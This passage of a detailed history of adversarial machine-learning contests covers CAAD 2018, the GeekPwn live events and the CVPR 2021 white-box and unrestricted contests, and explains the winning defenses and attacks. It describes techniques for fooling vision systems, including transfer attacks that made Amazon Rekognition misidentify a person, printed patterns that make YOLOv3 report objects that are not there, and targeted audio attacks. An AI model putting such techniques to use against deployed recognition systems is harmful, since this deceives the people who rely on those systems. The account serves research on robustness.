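Sharma and colleagues do not mention this rule, and they call the format identical to that of 2017 apart from the perturbation and computing limits. GeekPwn's results announcement doesn't explain the scoring, but the scores strongly support Xie and colleagues' account. In Sharma and colleagues' own tests, their defense correctly labelled 42% of images altered by their winning non-targeted attack, 44% of those altered by the momentum attack and 63% of those altered by a one-step attack, but it scored only 8.6% in the contest. A score that low is easy to explain if every photograph had to survive 48 attacks,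 but it would be surprising as an average across attacks, given the defense's results against two strong attacks and a weak one.

No source explains how the organizers scored the attacks in 2018.

Xie and colleagues also applied the all-or-nothing rule to the guided denoiser that had won in 2017, testing it against five of the best attacks from that year at ε = 32. Its accuracy was 0.04%, rising to 13.4% without the two most damaging attacks. Those two were Akiba's trained network and toshi_k's attack, on which the strongest CAAD entrants were building.

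### The winning defense

The winning team, FAIR & JHU, came from Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University. Its defense deals with noise inside the classifier. Each layer turns the panda photograph into feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a pattern appears at each place in the picture. For an unaltered photograph, the large numbers tend to lie on meaningful parts, such as the panda. Xie and colleagues found that an adversarial example also produces large numbers in irrelevant areas, such as empty background.

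This was the amplification that Liao and colleagues had described in 2017. They had cleaned the picture before it reached the classifier, whereas Xie and colleagues inserted denoising blocks between the classifier's layers to clean the feature maps directly. The most effective kind computes a weighted average:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the features at place $i$ in the map, and $y_i$ for the cleaned features. The weight $f(x_i, x_j)$ is larger when the features at the two places are similar, and $C(x)$ scales the result. The formula therefore averages the features at one of the panda's ears mainly with those at the other ear and at similar places. This averaging preserves what the places have in common and tends to cancel out noise that differs between them.

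Averaging can also remove useful detail, so the block adds its result to the original features:

$$z_i = x_i + M y_i$$

During training, the classifier learns a set of weights, $M$, that controls how the cleaned features combine with the originals. Removing $M$ reduced accuracy under a 100-step attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and training failed without the original features.

The team combined the blocks with adversarial training. For each batch of photographs, it ran a 30-step attack on the current version of the classifier, with a limit of ε = 16, and then trained the classifier only on the altered images. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image along the gradient and brings it back within the limit whenever it goes too far.

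Running 30 attack steps before each update means this training takes about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. Training ResNet-152, a standard classifier with 152 layers, took about 52 hours on 128 Nvidia V100 graphics processors. Facebook's team had the computing power to do this, but few other entrants did. Sharma and colleagues had considered adversarial training on ImageNet computationally impractical and used public models trained by others, which attackers could also download.

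Xie and colleagues measured the two components separately. The first results column below covers the five 2017 attacks at ε = 32 under the all-or-nothing rule, and the second covers a 100-step white-box PGD attack at ε = 16.

| Classifier | Five 2017 attacks | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, adversarial training only | 43.1% | 41.7% |
| With four denoising blocks | 46.4% | 45.5% |
| With denoising blocks throughout | 49.5% | Not reported |

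Adversarial training alone accounts for most of the result, and the blocks added between three and six percentage points. Part of this gain may come from the extra layers rather than the averaging, since four blocks with the averaging removed still raised accuracy against the 2017 attacks to 44.1%. Blocks that averaged only over neighbouring positions did about as well, at 43.6% to 44.4%.

For the contest, Xie and colleagues used a related classifier, ResNeXt-101, with denoising blocks throughout. It was a single model, whereas Tsinghua's winning entry the year before had averaged four. It scored 50.6% at ε = 32, although they had trained their models at ε = 16.

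The denoising block alone does not significantly reduce accuracy on unaltered images, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The whole method, which also includes adversarial training, does reduce it. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 with four blocks correctly labelled 65.3% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 79.1% for the same classifier after ordinary training.

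Sharma and colleagues placed third in the defense contest without such computing power. Their defense relied on knowing ε in advance. A colour value between 0 and 255 takes eight binary digits, or bits, and the defense kept only the two most significant, reducing the scale to four levels, each 64 values wide. The team reasoned that this would remove any perturbation of up to 32.

That is not guaranteed. A red value of 120 is in the level from 64 to 127, and an attack can raise it to 152, which is in the next level. At ε = 32, an attack can move any value from 32 to 223 into a different level. The team's own non-targeted attack beat this version of the defense on 98% of images.

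Two additions made the defense usable. Random noise raised its accuracy against the team's attack from 2.0% to 23.8%. The team also knew that its attack usually made classifiers answer "jigsaw puzzle", so it had the defense choose the second most probable label whenever "jigsaw puzzle" came first, which raised accuracy to 42.0%. This second change does not help against attacks that lead to other labels, and it would mislabel a real jigsaw puzzle. But under the all-or-nothing rule, a defense that failed against this one attack could not score well.

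### The ranking and the teams

GeekPwn announced the following top five in each track. The defense scores come from Xie and colleagues, who do not name the other teams.

| Place | Non-targeted attack | Targeted attack | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ysharma1126 | ysharma1126 | FAIR & JHU, 50.6% |
| 2 | Labmem2018 | TSAIL | TSAIL, 40.8% |
| 3 | TSAIL | NorthwestSec | ysharma1126, 8.6% |
| 4 | NorthwestSec | Teaflow | DLight, 3.6% |
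| 5 | Teaflow | RNG | Kunlin, 0.6% |

GeekPwn wrote that nearly a hundred teams competed. It may have counted registrations or teams from the earlier rounds, since the final scoring of defenses involved 48 attacks and somewhat more than 20 defenses. The NIPS contest had many more of both.

The winners of all three tracks were mainly from North American institutions. Yash Sharma had studied at the Cooper Union in New York and was an intern at Borealis AI, a Canadian research institute. Moustafa Alzantot was a doctoral student at UCLA. The team's report lists Tien-Dung Le at Proximus, a Belgian telecommunications company, while GeekPwn mentions only his doctorate from Japan and his work at universities and start-ups.

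FAIR & JHU was an American team by affiliation, but the Chinese AI company YiTu partly funded its work through a gift to Xie and his adviser, Alan Yuille. Xie did the work as an intern at Facebook.

TSAIL, the Tsinghua team, came second or third in every track. GeekPwn names four members, including Yinpeng Dong, first author on the 2017 momentum paper.

NorthwestSec's country is unclear. In a DEF CON talk, the team introduced itself as Northwest Security, a five-member team of independent security researchers and data engineers. According to the talk's abstract, the team had demonstrated an attack on Google's reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots, at GeekPwn's 2017 session in Silicon Valley. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the team is based in the United States. GeekPwn doesn't list members or countries for Labmem2018, Teaflow, RNG or Kunlin.

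The sources disagree about DLight's members and track. GeekPwn lists the team only in the defense track and describes its members as a current and a former researcher at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, and a doctoral graduate or student of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. GeekPwn's announcement names both the former researcher and the doctoral member as He Xindong, which may be a mistake. Xiaoyi Dong and colleagues claim the DLight name for their own non-targeted attack, and their report gives a USTC contact address beginning with "dlight". Two teams may have used the same name, or GeekPwn may have listed the wrong members. Both accounts place the team in China.

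The USTC researchers also claim second and third place in the non-targeted track, as Hooin Zira and DLight. GeekPwn gives those places to Labmem2018 and TSAIL. Both claims could be right if Labmem2018 was another name for Hooin Zira and GeekPwn allowed the group only one prize, which would have moved TSAIL up to third, but this is a guess. GeekPwn lists NorthwestSec fourth, as does the blog post on that team's report. If the USTC claim is right, trained networks took at least the first two places.

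### Later attacks on the winning defense

Athalye and Carlini's white-box attack had reduced the 2017 winner to 0% accuracy at ε = 4. Xie and colleagues ran white-box attacks on their own defense, computing gradients through the denoising blocks. Their contest entry kept 56.0% accuracy under a ten-step attack and 40.4% under a 100-step attack, both at ε = 16.

The team also published its models, so others could attack them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) tried a new white-box attack on them in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*. Their method draws on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores many possible solutions by simulating an object that slides over a surface. In practice, the attack keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to adjust the step size for each colour value. It can produce a series of different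 adversarial examples from one photograph.

On the published ResNeXt-101 model with denoising blocks, the targeted attacks had these success rates at ε = 16:

| Attack | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.00% | 31.56% |
| PGD with momentum | 3.44% | 23.78% |
| Wang and colleagues' attack | 17.54% | 36.36% |

After ten steps, the new attack's success rate was more than three times that of PGD, but after 100 steps it was less than five percentage points higher. The attack weakened the defense but did not break it. Adding momentum, which had helped attacks transfer in 2017, lowered its success rate. Wang and colleagues also tested adversarially trained ResNet-152 models with and without denoising blocks. After 100 steps, their attack succeeded on 31.5% of images when the model had the blocks and 35.1% when it did not, which again suggests that the blocks have a modest effect.

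These success rates are not directly comparable with Xie and colleagues' accuracy figures, because any wrong label lowers accuracy, but normally only the chosen label counts as a success. Under 100 steps of PGD, the contest entry already mislabelled about 60% of images, including those it would have got wrong without an attack.

Both teams used targeted attacks for their white-box tests on ImageNet. Non-targeted attacks are easier, so the defense's accuracy against them is probably lower than 40.4%.

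## The live CAAD contests in Las Vegas and Shanghai, and what GeekPwn ran next

While the online contest was still open, GeekPwn invited six teams to a live contest, the CAAD CTF, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. The teams attacked each other's image classifiers, whereas teams in an ordinary capture-the-flag contest (CTF) break into each other's computers and protect their own.

KEEN dated the event to 11 August 2018, but the CTF probably took place on 10 August. TechNode's *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018) gave that date in June. The user LG_Cat also posted a notice on the Hak5 hacking forum that scheduled the contest for 10 August, from 10:00 to 13:09, and a programme of talks called the CAAD Village for 10 and 11 August. Hou and Zhou (2018) opened one day of the Village with *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, and the host mentioned that the CTF had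 taken place the day before, which fits only if the contest was on the first day. The time difference may explain KEEN's date, since 10:00 on 10 August in Las Vegas was 1 a.m. on 11 August in Shanghai.

### Six rounds at DEF CON

The contest began with an accuracy test of each team's classifier. Without this test, a team could have entered a program that gave a meaningless answer to every picture, and no attacker could have controlled its answers.

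Six rounds followed. In each round, every team received a different, unseen image, and the judges chose an object. Each team then had to carry out a targeted attack, altering its image so that a rival's classifier would classify it as that object. For example, a team might have to alter the panda photograph so that it was classified as a teapot. KEEN reports that a random draw on the day decided who attacked whom.

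Teams could not see inside a rival's model or send it test images, according to an article about the contest on Alibaba Cloud's website (2018). They therefore depended on transfer. According to *How to Leverage the Open Source Information* (2018), a talk that the second-placed team, NorthWestSec, gave just after the contest, each team could enter only one defense but could use any number and kind of attacks. The defense had to classify an image within a time limit, apparently two seconds, although the talk's automatic transcript is garbled at this point.

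The contest ran six rounds in about three hours, which left roughly half an hour for each. NorthWestSec had prepared strong but slow attacks, so it could try only one or two per round. The speaker said the team had been wrong to ignore speed.

If each team altered one image per round, the whole contest had only 36 attacks. The NIPS final used 5,000 images and ran every attack against every defense. A lucky draw or one easy photograph could therefore change the live ranking but not the online one. KEEN published the teams' places but no scores, and these accounts omit the perturbation limit and the names of the judges who chose the objects.

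### How the teams attacked and defended

NorthWestSec collected published attack code instead of writing its own, and tested how often each attack produced the chosen label. An attack built on the classifier Inception v3 succeeded on about 89% of images against that model but on none against two adversarially trained models. The team then made three altered versions of each image, one per model, and averaged them. The averaged image fooled all three models but failed completely against the guided denoiser and the random padding, the two best defenses of 2017.

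So the team prepared a separate attack for each defense it could find. It computed gradients through Tsinghua's published denoiser and got about 98% of images classified as the chosen label. One of the denoiser's authors was in the audience when the speaker explained this attack.

NorthWestSec's own defense combined the same two 2017 programs. It passed each image to both and compared their labels. If the labels differed, it treated the image as altered and returned zero or a random label. That would be useless in a product that has to identify what is in a picture, but it suited a contest in which an attacker needed one particular wrong answer.

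An attack could still fool both classifiers in the same way, so the team added a check that did not use a neural network. It used k-means clustering to sort images into ten groups of similar pictures. In a test with 1,000 photographs, 94% of the altered versions landed in the same group as their originals. If the altered panda landed in a group where teapots were rare, the defense would reject the label "teapot". The team also put an image filter in front of the denoiser to smooth out faint noise while preserving edges. This cut the success rate of one attack from 96% to between 40% and 50%.

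In NorthWestSec's own tests, six strong attacks almost never succeeded against the finished defense. It still lost points in the contest, and the speaker thought the clustering step needed the most work.

The Tsinghua team, TSAIL, won with much the same attack as in 2017. According to Alibaba Cloud, the team applied momentum to a combination of well-known classifiers, including Inception v4, ResNet and DenseNet. In 2017 the team had guessed which public models its rivals used. This approach probably still helped in Las Vegas, where at least one rival had built its defense partly on Tsinghua's denoiser.

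The same article describes two defenses from the Tsinghua laboratory but does not make clear whether the team used them that day. One trains a classifier to give "panda" a high probability when shown an ordinary picture of a panda, and to divide the rest equally among the wrong labels. An adversarial example tends to produce a less even spread, so the program can flag it as suspicious even when the top label has a high probability.

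Hou and Zhou of Tencent's Blade Team instead changed an image to make the classifier's internal layers respond as differently as possible from how they responded to the original. They also smoothed the added noise, because jagged noise transfers poorly and is easier to filter out. For defense, they trained a classifier to keep the two responses close, much as Liao and colleagues had trained the denoiser. Blade did not reach the top three.

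| Place | Team | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | Tsinghua University |
| 2 | NorthWestSec | Independent researchers |
| 3 | YYZZ | Yale graduates, probably working at Microsoft and Google |
| Below third | UCNESL | Probably a UCLA doctoral student and a visiting scientist at Cornell |
| Below third | Blade | Tencent |
| Below third | JD-Omega | The Chinese retailer JD.com, probably with a Penn State student |

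KEEN doesn't name the members of most of these teams, but each team gave a talk at the Village, and the speakers' biographies supply some of the missing names. YYZZ matches the initials of Yao Zhao of Microsoft and Yuzhe Zhao of Google Research, who both have Yale doctorates and presented *High Frequenzy Targeted Attacks* (Zhao and Zhao, 2018). UCNESL seems to have included Alzantot and Sharma, who presented *Practical adversarial attacks against challenging models environments* (Alzantot and Sharma, 2018). With Le, they won both attack tracks of the online contest that autumn. Their lower place in Las Vegas is another reason not to read much into a ranking based on so few images.

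### The talks at the CAAD Village

The Village had ten talks, six of them from the competing teams. The other four came from Clemson University, the University of California, Baidu's X-Lab and Tencent's Yunding Lab. KEEN also reports two talks on the main stage. One was about a neural network trained to hide faces from face detectors. In the other, Bo Li discussed ways to detect altered inputs, for instance by checking whether neighbouring parts of an image are consistent.

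Several of the talks dealt with tasks other than labelling photographs. In *Magic Tricks for Self-driving Cars*, Xu (2018) attacked YOLOv3, an object detector that draws boxes around the things it finds in a picture, and made it report objects that weren't there. To help the printed pattern still work despite a camera's distortions, he smoothed it, favoured colours that a printer can reproduce, and varied it at random while computing it. He called the work a proof of concept and did not target any carmaker.

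*Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori and Kamsetty, 2018) describes a way to make a speech recognition program transcribe a recording as a chosen phrase, without access to the program's weights. From a set of slightly altered recordings, Taori and Kamsetty selected those whose transcripts were closest to the phrase and combined them into a new generation. Once the transcripts were close to the phrase, they estimated gradients by making small changes and observing the output. After 3,000 generations, the transcripts were on average 89.25% similar to the chosen phrases, and the recordings were still 94.6% similar to the originals. The two were undergraduates at Berkeley, though KEEN introduced them as graduate students.

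Tencent researcher Bo Shi described using a generative adversarial network to produce malware that antivirus programs miss. Pang Tianyu presented the momentum attack by Dong and colleagues for Tsinghua.

The biographies also show connections between Chinese companies and American universities that are missing from KEEN's list of institutions. Xu was a doctoral student at the University of Virginia and did his work as an intern at Baidu. Wenbo Guo, who spoke in *Explanation* (Guo and Cuevas 2018), was a doctoral student at Penn State and an intern at JD.com's security research center in Silicon Valley. The companies had hired the students themselves, so these connections did not depend on GeekPwn. KEEN's list of speakers includes none of the three researchers whom GeekPwn advertised as judges or directors.

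### The Shanghai final and Amazon's celebrity recognition

GeekPwn held a second CAAD CTF on 24 October 2018, on stage at the Himalaya Art Center in Shanghai. Six teams again took part. GeekPwn lists IYSWIM first, OWLET second and TSAIL third, with special mentions for Blade, RNG and USTC-ALIBABA.

IYSWIM had two members, Yuxin Wu of Facebook AI Research and Cihang Xie of Johns Hopkins University. Both also belonged to the larger team that won the online defense track. Xie had also used the name IYSWIM for the defense that placed second in 2017. Yicai Global's *Chinese Hackers Crack Amazon Code So That Anyone Can Be Arnold Schwarzenegger*, published the day after the final, mistakenly gives the team six members, perhaps confusing the number of members with the number of teams.

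Yicai Global reports that the teams had to make AI systems label a spacecraft as a stone, treat missiles as safe objects, and identify the event's host, Jiang Changjian, as Arnold Schwarzenegger. The third task used the celebrity recognition feature of Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image analysis service. IYSWIM succeeded in 20 minutes and was the only team to complete all three tasks. The other five teams made about 90 attempts without success. According to GeekPwn, the Schwarzenegger picture won IYSWIM the contest.

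The headline is misleading, because nobody needed Amazon's code. Wu told Yicai Global that he had found code for FaceNet, a face recognition model designed at Google, online and used it to train for the contest. FaceNet turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, and two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists. Neither account explains the attack in detail, but the usual method with such a model is to look for

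$$\min_{x^{adv}} \lVert F(x^{adv}) - F(s) \rVert_2 \quad \text{with} \quad |x^{adv}_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the photograph of Jiang, $s$ is a photograph of Schwarzenegger, and $F$ is the model that produces the lists. The double bars measure the distance between the two lists, and the condition on the right keeps the change to each colour value within the perturbation limit. The attacker changes Jiang's picture until the model places it near Schwarzenegger's, then gives it to Amazon and hopes the change transfers.

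That is a harder kind of transfer than most CAAD entrants had needed. Many defenders in the online contest had built on public classifiers, but Amazon did not publish its model. The attacker's noise also had to work after whatever processing Amazon's service applied before recognizing the face. Such systems typically find, crop and resize the face, and any of these steps can destroy carefully calculated noise. However, a customer can submit a picture, see the answer and try again, which the Las Vegas rules did not allow. The 90 failed attempts may have been such submissions.

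A fixed set of classifiers is much better for comparing attacks, because every program is tested on the same models and images, and researchers can repeat the test years later. Amazon could change its service at any time, and one success with one face gives no success rate. Neither report states how much the picture had changed, whether Amazon's system was confident in its answer, or whether the team altered a digital file or showed something to a camera. The other teams failed, which suggests that the service was not easy to fool in this way.

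Neither report mentions GeekPwn asking Amazon for permission, telling it about the result or receiving a reply. KEEN reported other flaws to the manufacturers, so it may have told Amazon without announcing it. It is unclear what Amazon could have done in response, because the picture of Jiang exploited a general weakness of neural networks that nobody could fully fix, whereas a manufacturer can often fix a software flaw with an update.

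### CAAD in 2019 and GeekPwn's later history

CAAD returned at GeekPwn's Shanghai event on 24 October 2019 with more varied targets. A preview published two days earlier, Huanqiu's *GeekPwn2019打响极客下一战,剑指产业互联网安全* (2019), describes an image CTF, a speech challenge and an "invisibility" challenge (隐身挑战赛). Entrants were to make a speech recognition system misinterpret audio, make an image recognition system identify an ordinary person as a celebrity, and prevent an AI from detecting a person on camera.

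Hiding a person can be harder than adding an object, as Xu did. A detector like YOLOv3 scores thousands of possible boxes in each picture by how likely each is to contain an object. An attacker can add a false stop sign by raising the score of a single box, but hiding someone requires lowering the score of every box that would reveal them, and keeping those scores low as the person moves.

CAAD was probably no longer jointly organized in 2019. Huanqiu's preview names no judges for it and no partner from outside China. The entrants it mentions were students at Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, and researchers from Tencent. For other parts of the event, GeekPwn's named partners were Tencent's Yunding Lab, the robot maker UBTECH and RC2, a laboratory that specializes in detecting hidden cameras and bugs. The preview is promotional and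 its list of entrants is incomplete, so a Western judge or team may have taken part. But GeekPwn had put Google Brain and Berkeley near the top of its publicity in 2018, so it would be strange for the preview to omit them if they were still involved.

How CAAD ended is unclear. GeekPwn reportedly continued under the name GEEKCON, but there is no clear public record of whether CAAD continued with it, or whether Kurakin, Goodfellow or Song had any role after 2018. GEEKCON's status in 2026 is also uncertain.

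## Alibaba's contests at IJCAI 2019 and CVPR 2021

The Chinese company Alibaba held its own contest, the Alibaba Adversarial AI Challenge, at IJCAI, an international AI conference that met in Macao in August 2019. The contest proposal (IJCAI, 2019) keeps the three tracks of NIPS 2017 and CAAD: non-targeted attack, targeted attack and defense. Instead of reusing the earlier contests' images, Alibaba planned to release 110,000 product images from online shopping, in 110 categories, which entrants could use to train defenses or build attacks.

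All three organizers worked for Alibaba. Yuan He developed content moderation systems in the security department, Hui Xue led a team of more than 50 engineers and scientists there, and Yiting Wang ran Tianchi, the company's platform for data science contests. Tianchi had hosted a contest for IJCAI every year since 2015. The proposal does not specify a perturbation limit, a scoring rule or prizes. Its dates are 15 February to 31 May 2018, but the year is probably a misprint for 2019. The list of competitions from IJCAI (2019) also includes a four-hour session on 15 August.

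Neither document lists a Western organizer, adviser or judge. IJCAI hosted Alibaba's session, but that does not make the contest jointly organized.

### Who ran the two contests of 2021

Two years later, He and Xue organized two more contests, tied to a workshop at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. In one, entrants designed white-box attacks on published defenses; in the other, they attacked ImageNet classifiers with no perturbation limit. They submitted entries through Tianchi from late January to about 1 April 2021. The workshop took place on Zoom on 19 June and ended with a session for the winners.

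CVPR's *Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* (2021) lists twelve organizers:

| Institution | Faculty organizers | Student organizers |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Dawn Song | Xinyun Chen |
| University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign | Bo Li | Probably Fan Wu, Chulin Xie and Boxin Wang |
| Tsinghua University | Zhu Jun, Hang Su | Yinpeng Dong, Qi-An Fu |
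| Alibaba | Hui Xue, Yuan He | None |

Song and Zhu had both been on GeekPwn's list of CAAD judges, and a Bo Li had spoken at its Las Vegas event.

Accounts differ on who organized the contests, as distinct from the workshop. Su (2021) listed Tsinghua, Illinois and Alibaba Security as the organizers in *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K*, a message to a mailing list for vision researchers. The contestant c0ldstudy credited only Tsinghua and Illinois in *CVPR Competition 6 Summary*. Tianchi's official page for the unrestricted contest, *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI* (2021), mentions Alibaba Security and Tsinghua but not Illinois. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), which describes the winning white-box method, also names only Alibaba and Tsinghua.

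The contest reports support the narrower version. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu et al., 2021) names Zhu's group at Tsinghua and Alibaba Security as the organizers of the white-box contest. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao et al., 2021) covers the other contest. Of the twelve workshop organizers, only the six from Tsinghua and Alibaba are authors of either report, and all six are authors of both. The author lists also include researchers from three Western universities (Indiana, Wisconsin–Madison and Waterloo), who were contestants.

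Such a clean split in authorship suggests that Tsinghua and Alibaba ran the contests, while the Berkeley and Illinois organizers worked on the workshop. Song and Li may still have advised on the rules, since people can help to organize a contest without writing it up. The contests count as jointly organized because Su's call lists Illinois as an organizer.

The Tsinghua organizers Dong and Zhu, along with their colleague Pang Tianyu, had competed in the NIPS 2017 contest and co-wrote the report on it with Kurakin and colleagues.

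The two contests were the sixth phase of Alibaba's AI Security Challengers Program, a series geared toward recruitment. The top 20 teams got a faster route through Alibaba Security's campus recruitment, and first prize was $20,000. In *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, a talk for Alibaba Security, Pang showed a slide advertising the $100,000 prize pool three times. A line in Chinese below the figure described using the standing of a top conference (顶会借势) to expand the program and raise its influence. The wording sounds like Alibaba's own marketing plan and suggests a simple reason for attaching the contests to a CVPR workshop.

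### The white-box contest

Weak attacks make defenses look stronger than they are, as had happened with Tsinghua's own denoiser. The organizers therefore wanted a general attack that would accurately measure the strength of any defense.

Entrants wrote only attacks. The organizers chose 30 published defenses as targets, all of them adversarially trained models. According to Dong and colleagues, they chose such models because they were the best defenses known, their outputs involve no randomness, and an attacker can compute their gradients.

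| Stage | Target models | Images | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 15 known models | 1,000 from CIFAR-10, 1,000 from ImageNet | All |
| II | 15 secret models | The same images | Best 100 |
| Final | The same secret models | 10,000 from each collection | Best 20 |

In each stage, 13 of the 15 models were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as birds and trucks, and the other two were trained on ImageNet. The secret models kept teams from tuning an attack to particular defenses. The contest was white-box in an unusual sense, because the attacking program had access to the gradients of every model, but the team that wrote it had not seen the models that decided the result.

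The perturbation limit was ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 4 for ImageNet, an eighth of CAAD's limit. Attacks could use a model's logits and compute gradients from them, but not the outputs of its inner layers.

The organizers also limited computation. An attack could average at most 100 gradient calculations and 200 predictions per image, and each gradient calculation also counted as a prediction. The run over all models had to finish within three hours on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. The organizers' baseline, a 100-step PGD attack, needed less than two hours.

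The score was the average used for non-targeted attacks in 2017, written as a percentage. Images that a model misclassified without any attack counted as successes, so an attack that changed nothing would have scored above zero.

More than 1,600 teams took part and made roughly 2,500 submissions, which suggests that most tried only once or twice. The organizers counted about 100 high-quality attacks.

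| Place | Team | Institution | Stage I | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green hand | University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | 52.53 | 51.104 |
| 2 | UM-SIAT | University of Macau, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 52.39 | 50.961 |
| 3 | S3L | ShanghaiTech University | 52.13 | 50.955 |
| 4 | BorderLine | Huazhong University of Science and Technology | 52.40 | 50.895 |
| 5 | Kanra | Indiana University, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 52.18 | 50.888 |
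| 6 | BalaBala2020 | Chinese University of Hong Kong | 51.89 | 50.887 |
| | Plain PGD | | 46.18 | Not reported |

The final tested each attack on 150,000 image-model pairs. The winner beat the second team by 0.143 points, or about 215 pairs, and the sixth by about 325 pairs. The order of the top six therefore means little, but their lead over plain PGD is large. In Stage I, the winner beat PGD by 6.35 points.

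### Where the improvement came from

BorderLine recorded its Stage I score after each change to its attack, which shows how much of that lead was new.

| Attack | Stage I score |
|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18 |
| With output diversified initialization | 51.76 |
| With several target labels as well | 52.09 |
| With momentum as well | 52.23 |
| With BorderLine's own starting points in place of the diversified ones | 52.40 |

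The first change alone gives almost nine-tenths of the winner's lead over PGD, and it came from a method that Yusuke Tashiro, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon published in 2020. PGD can get stuck if it has a bad starting point, so attackers restart it several times from random points near the image. But random changes to the pixels often have little effect on a classifier's output, so the restarts end up much alike. Tashiro and his co-authors pick a random direction in the logits, such as "more truck, less bird", and first move the image so that the logits shift that way. The restarts then begin from points where the classifier's outputs differ. BorderLine instead took the direction from the logits of another real picture.

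Most of the remaining gains came from dividing computation well among the images. The S3L team estimated that about half of the images were easy to attack and about 40% almost impossible, so the teams were competing over the last tenth. The rules capped only the average number of gradient calculations per image, so a team could stop as soon as the model misclassified an image, give up early on a hopeless one, and use the calculations it had saved on the images in between.

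To identify images it could not attack successfully, S3L first attacked each image with twice the permitted perturbation for only five steps. The program dropped the image if this attack failed; otherwise, it brought the perturbation back within the limit and continued from there. By the team's own figures, this method wrongly dropped about one image in 10,000.

The winning team also skipped difficult images. It restarted its attack 17 times, with more steps in the later runs, and reduced the step size within each run according to

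$$\eta_i = \eta_{min} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\eta_{max} - \eta_{min}\right)\left(1 + \cos\left(\frac{i \bmod T}{T}\,\pi\right)\right)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the size of step $i$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\eta_{max}$ and $\eta_{min}$ are the largest and smallest step sizes. On the scale of 0 to 255, the step size starts at 8, falls to about 4 halfway through and ends close to 0.008. This lets the search explore with large steps before it settles on the best nearby point with small ones.

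UM-SIAT dealt with a different weakness of PGD. Suppose a classifier gives the panda photograph a logit of 40 for "panda" and 10 for the next label. Its probability for "panda" is then so close to 1 that the computer rounds the loss to zero, and the gradient vanishes. The team divided all the logits by the gap between those two:

$$L = \ell_{ce}\left(\frac{z}{z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j},\; y\right)$$

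$z$ stands for the logits, $z_y$ for the logit of the correct label $y$, and $\ell_{ce}$ for the usual loss. After the division, "panda" leads by exactly 1, so the gradient is usable again. The team's program also ran a ten-step test on each model. If targeting specific wrong labels sharply reduced accuracy, the program used the rest of its budget to target the nine most promising ones.

That test suggests why PGD did so badly. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* gives results for five strong CIFAR-10 defenses, and PGD overestimated the accuracy of each by only about one percentage point compared with the winning team's method. The average gap on the contest's models was more than six points, probably because a few of them were far weaker than PGD indicated. The contest was meant to find such models, but the published scores are averages over all 15 models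 and do not show which ones were weak.

On the same five defenses, the winning method lowered accuracy by 0.06 to 0.10 points more than AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks. It used about a sixth as many gradient calculations and an eleventh as many predictions. The main gain was in speed, as expected from a contest with a tight computing budget.

### Whose defenses were the targets

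Dong and colleagues list the target models by author. Sorted by where those authors worked, they fall out as follows:

| Origin of the defense | Stage I | Stage II and final |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian and British institutions | 10 | 5 |
| Zhu's group at Tsinghua | 3 | 7 |
| Baidu's American laboratory, and other Chinese or mixed teams | 2 | 3 |

The Western models in Stage I came from MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Maryland and Princeton. Three came from the Carnegie Mellon group of Zico Kolter, who was an invited speaker at the workshop. The secret set had two models from the British laboratory DeepMind and one each from Borealis AI, Texas A&M with industrial partners, and Facebook with Johns Hopkins. Yash Sharma, who had won both of CAAD's attack tracks, co-authored the Borealis defense.

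The Facebook model was a ResNet-152 from Xie and colleagues' paper on feature denoising, the method that had won CAAD's defense track. In 2021, contestants ran white-box attacks on it at ε = 4, whereas Xie and colleagues had tested it at 16 and 32. Without scores for individual models, the contest results add nothing to Wang and colleagues' findings on its robustness.

Almost half of the secret models came from the organizers' own laboratory, and five of those seven came from a single paper, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, which compares small variations in how to train a model. An attack that suited this family of models gained an advantage on all five. None of the top six teams was from Tsinghua, so the choice did not obviously favor anyone, but a more varied set would have better tested whether an attack works in general.

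After the contest, the Tsinghua group built a public benchmark from the five best attacks and some standard ones. Researchers can upload their own attacks and defenses to the benchmark.

### The unrestricted contest

Without a perturbation limit, an attacker can change a picture as much as they like, provided people still see the same thing in it, for example by recolouring a panda or adding motion blur. But automatic scoring no longer works, because it would count pasting a photograph of a gibbon over the panda as a successful attack, even though "gibbon" would then be the correct label.

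Chen and colleagues used 15,000 pictures from ImageNet, 15 from each of its 1,000 categories. The target models had labelled all the pictures correctly before the attack. The researchers divided the pictures into three sets of 5,000, one for each stage. In the first two stages, contestants altered the pictures on their own computers and uploaded them up to five times a day. The contest was black-box because contestants did not know the target models, though they could see on the leaderboard how well they were doing.

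Stage I targeted three ordinary classifiers of different design: EfficientNet-B5, ResNeXt-101 and Inception v4. Stage II lasted only a week and used three larger ones, EfficientNet-L2, ViT-Large and ResNeSt-269. None was adversarially trained, according to the report's description, but the organizers padded and blurred each picture before classifying it, which gave the models some protection.

A program scored these two stages with the formula

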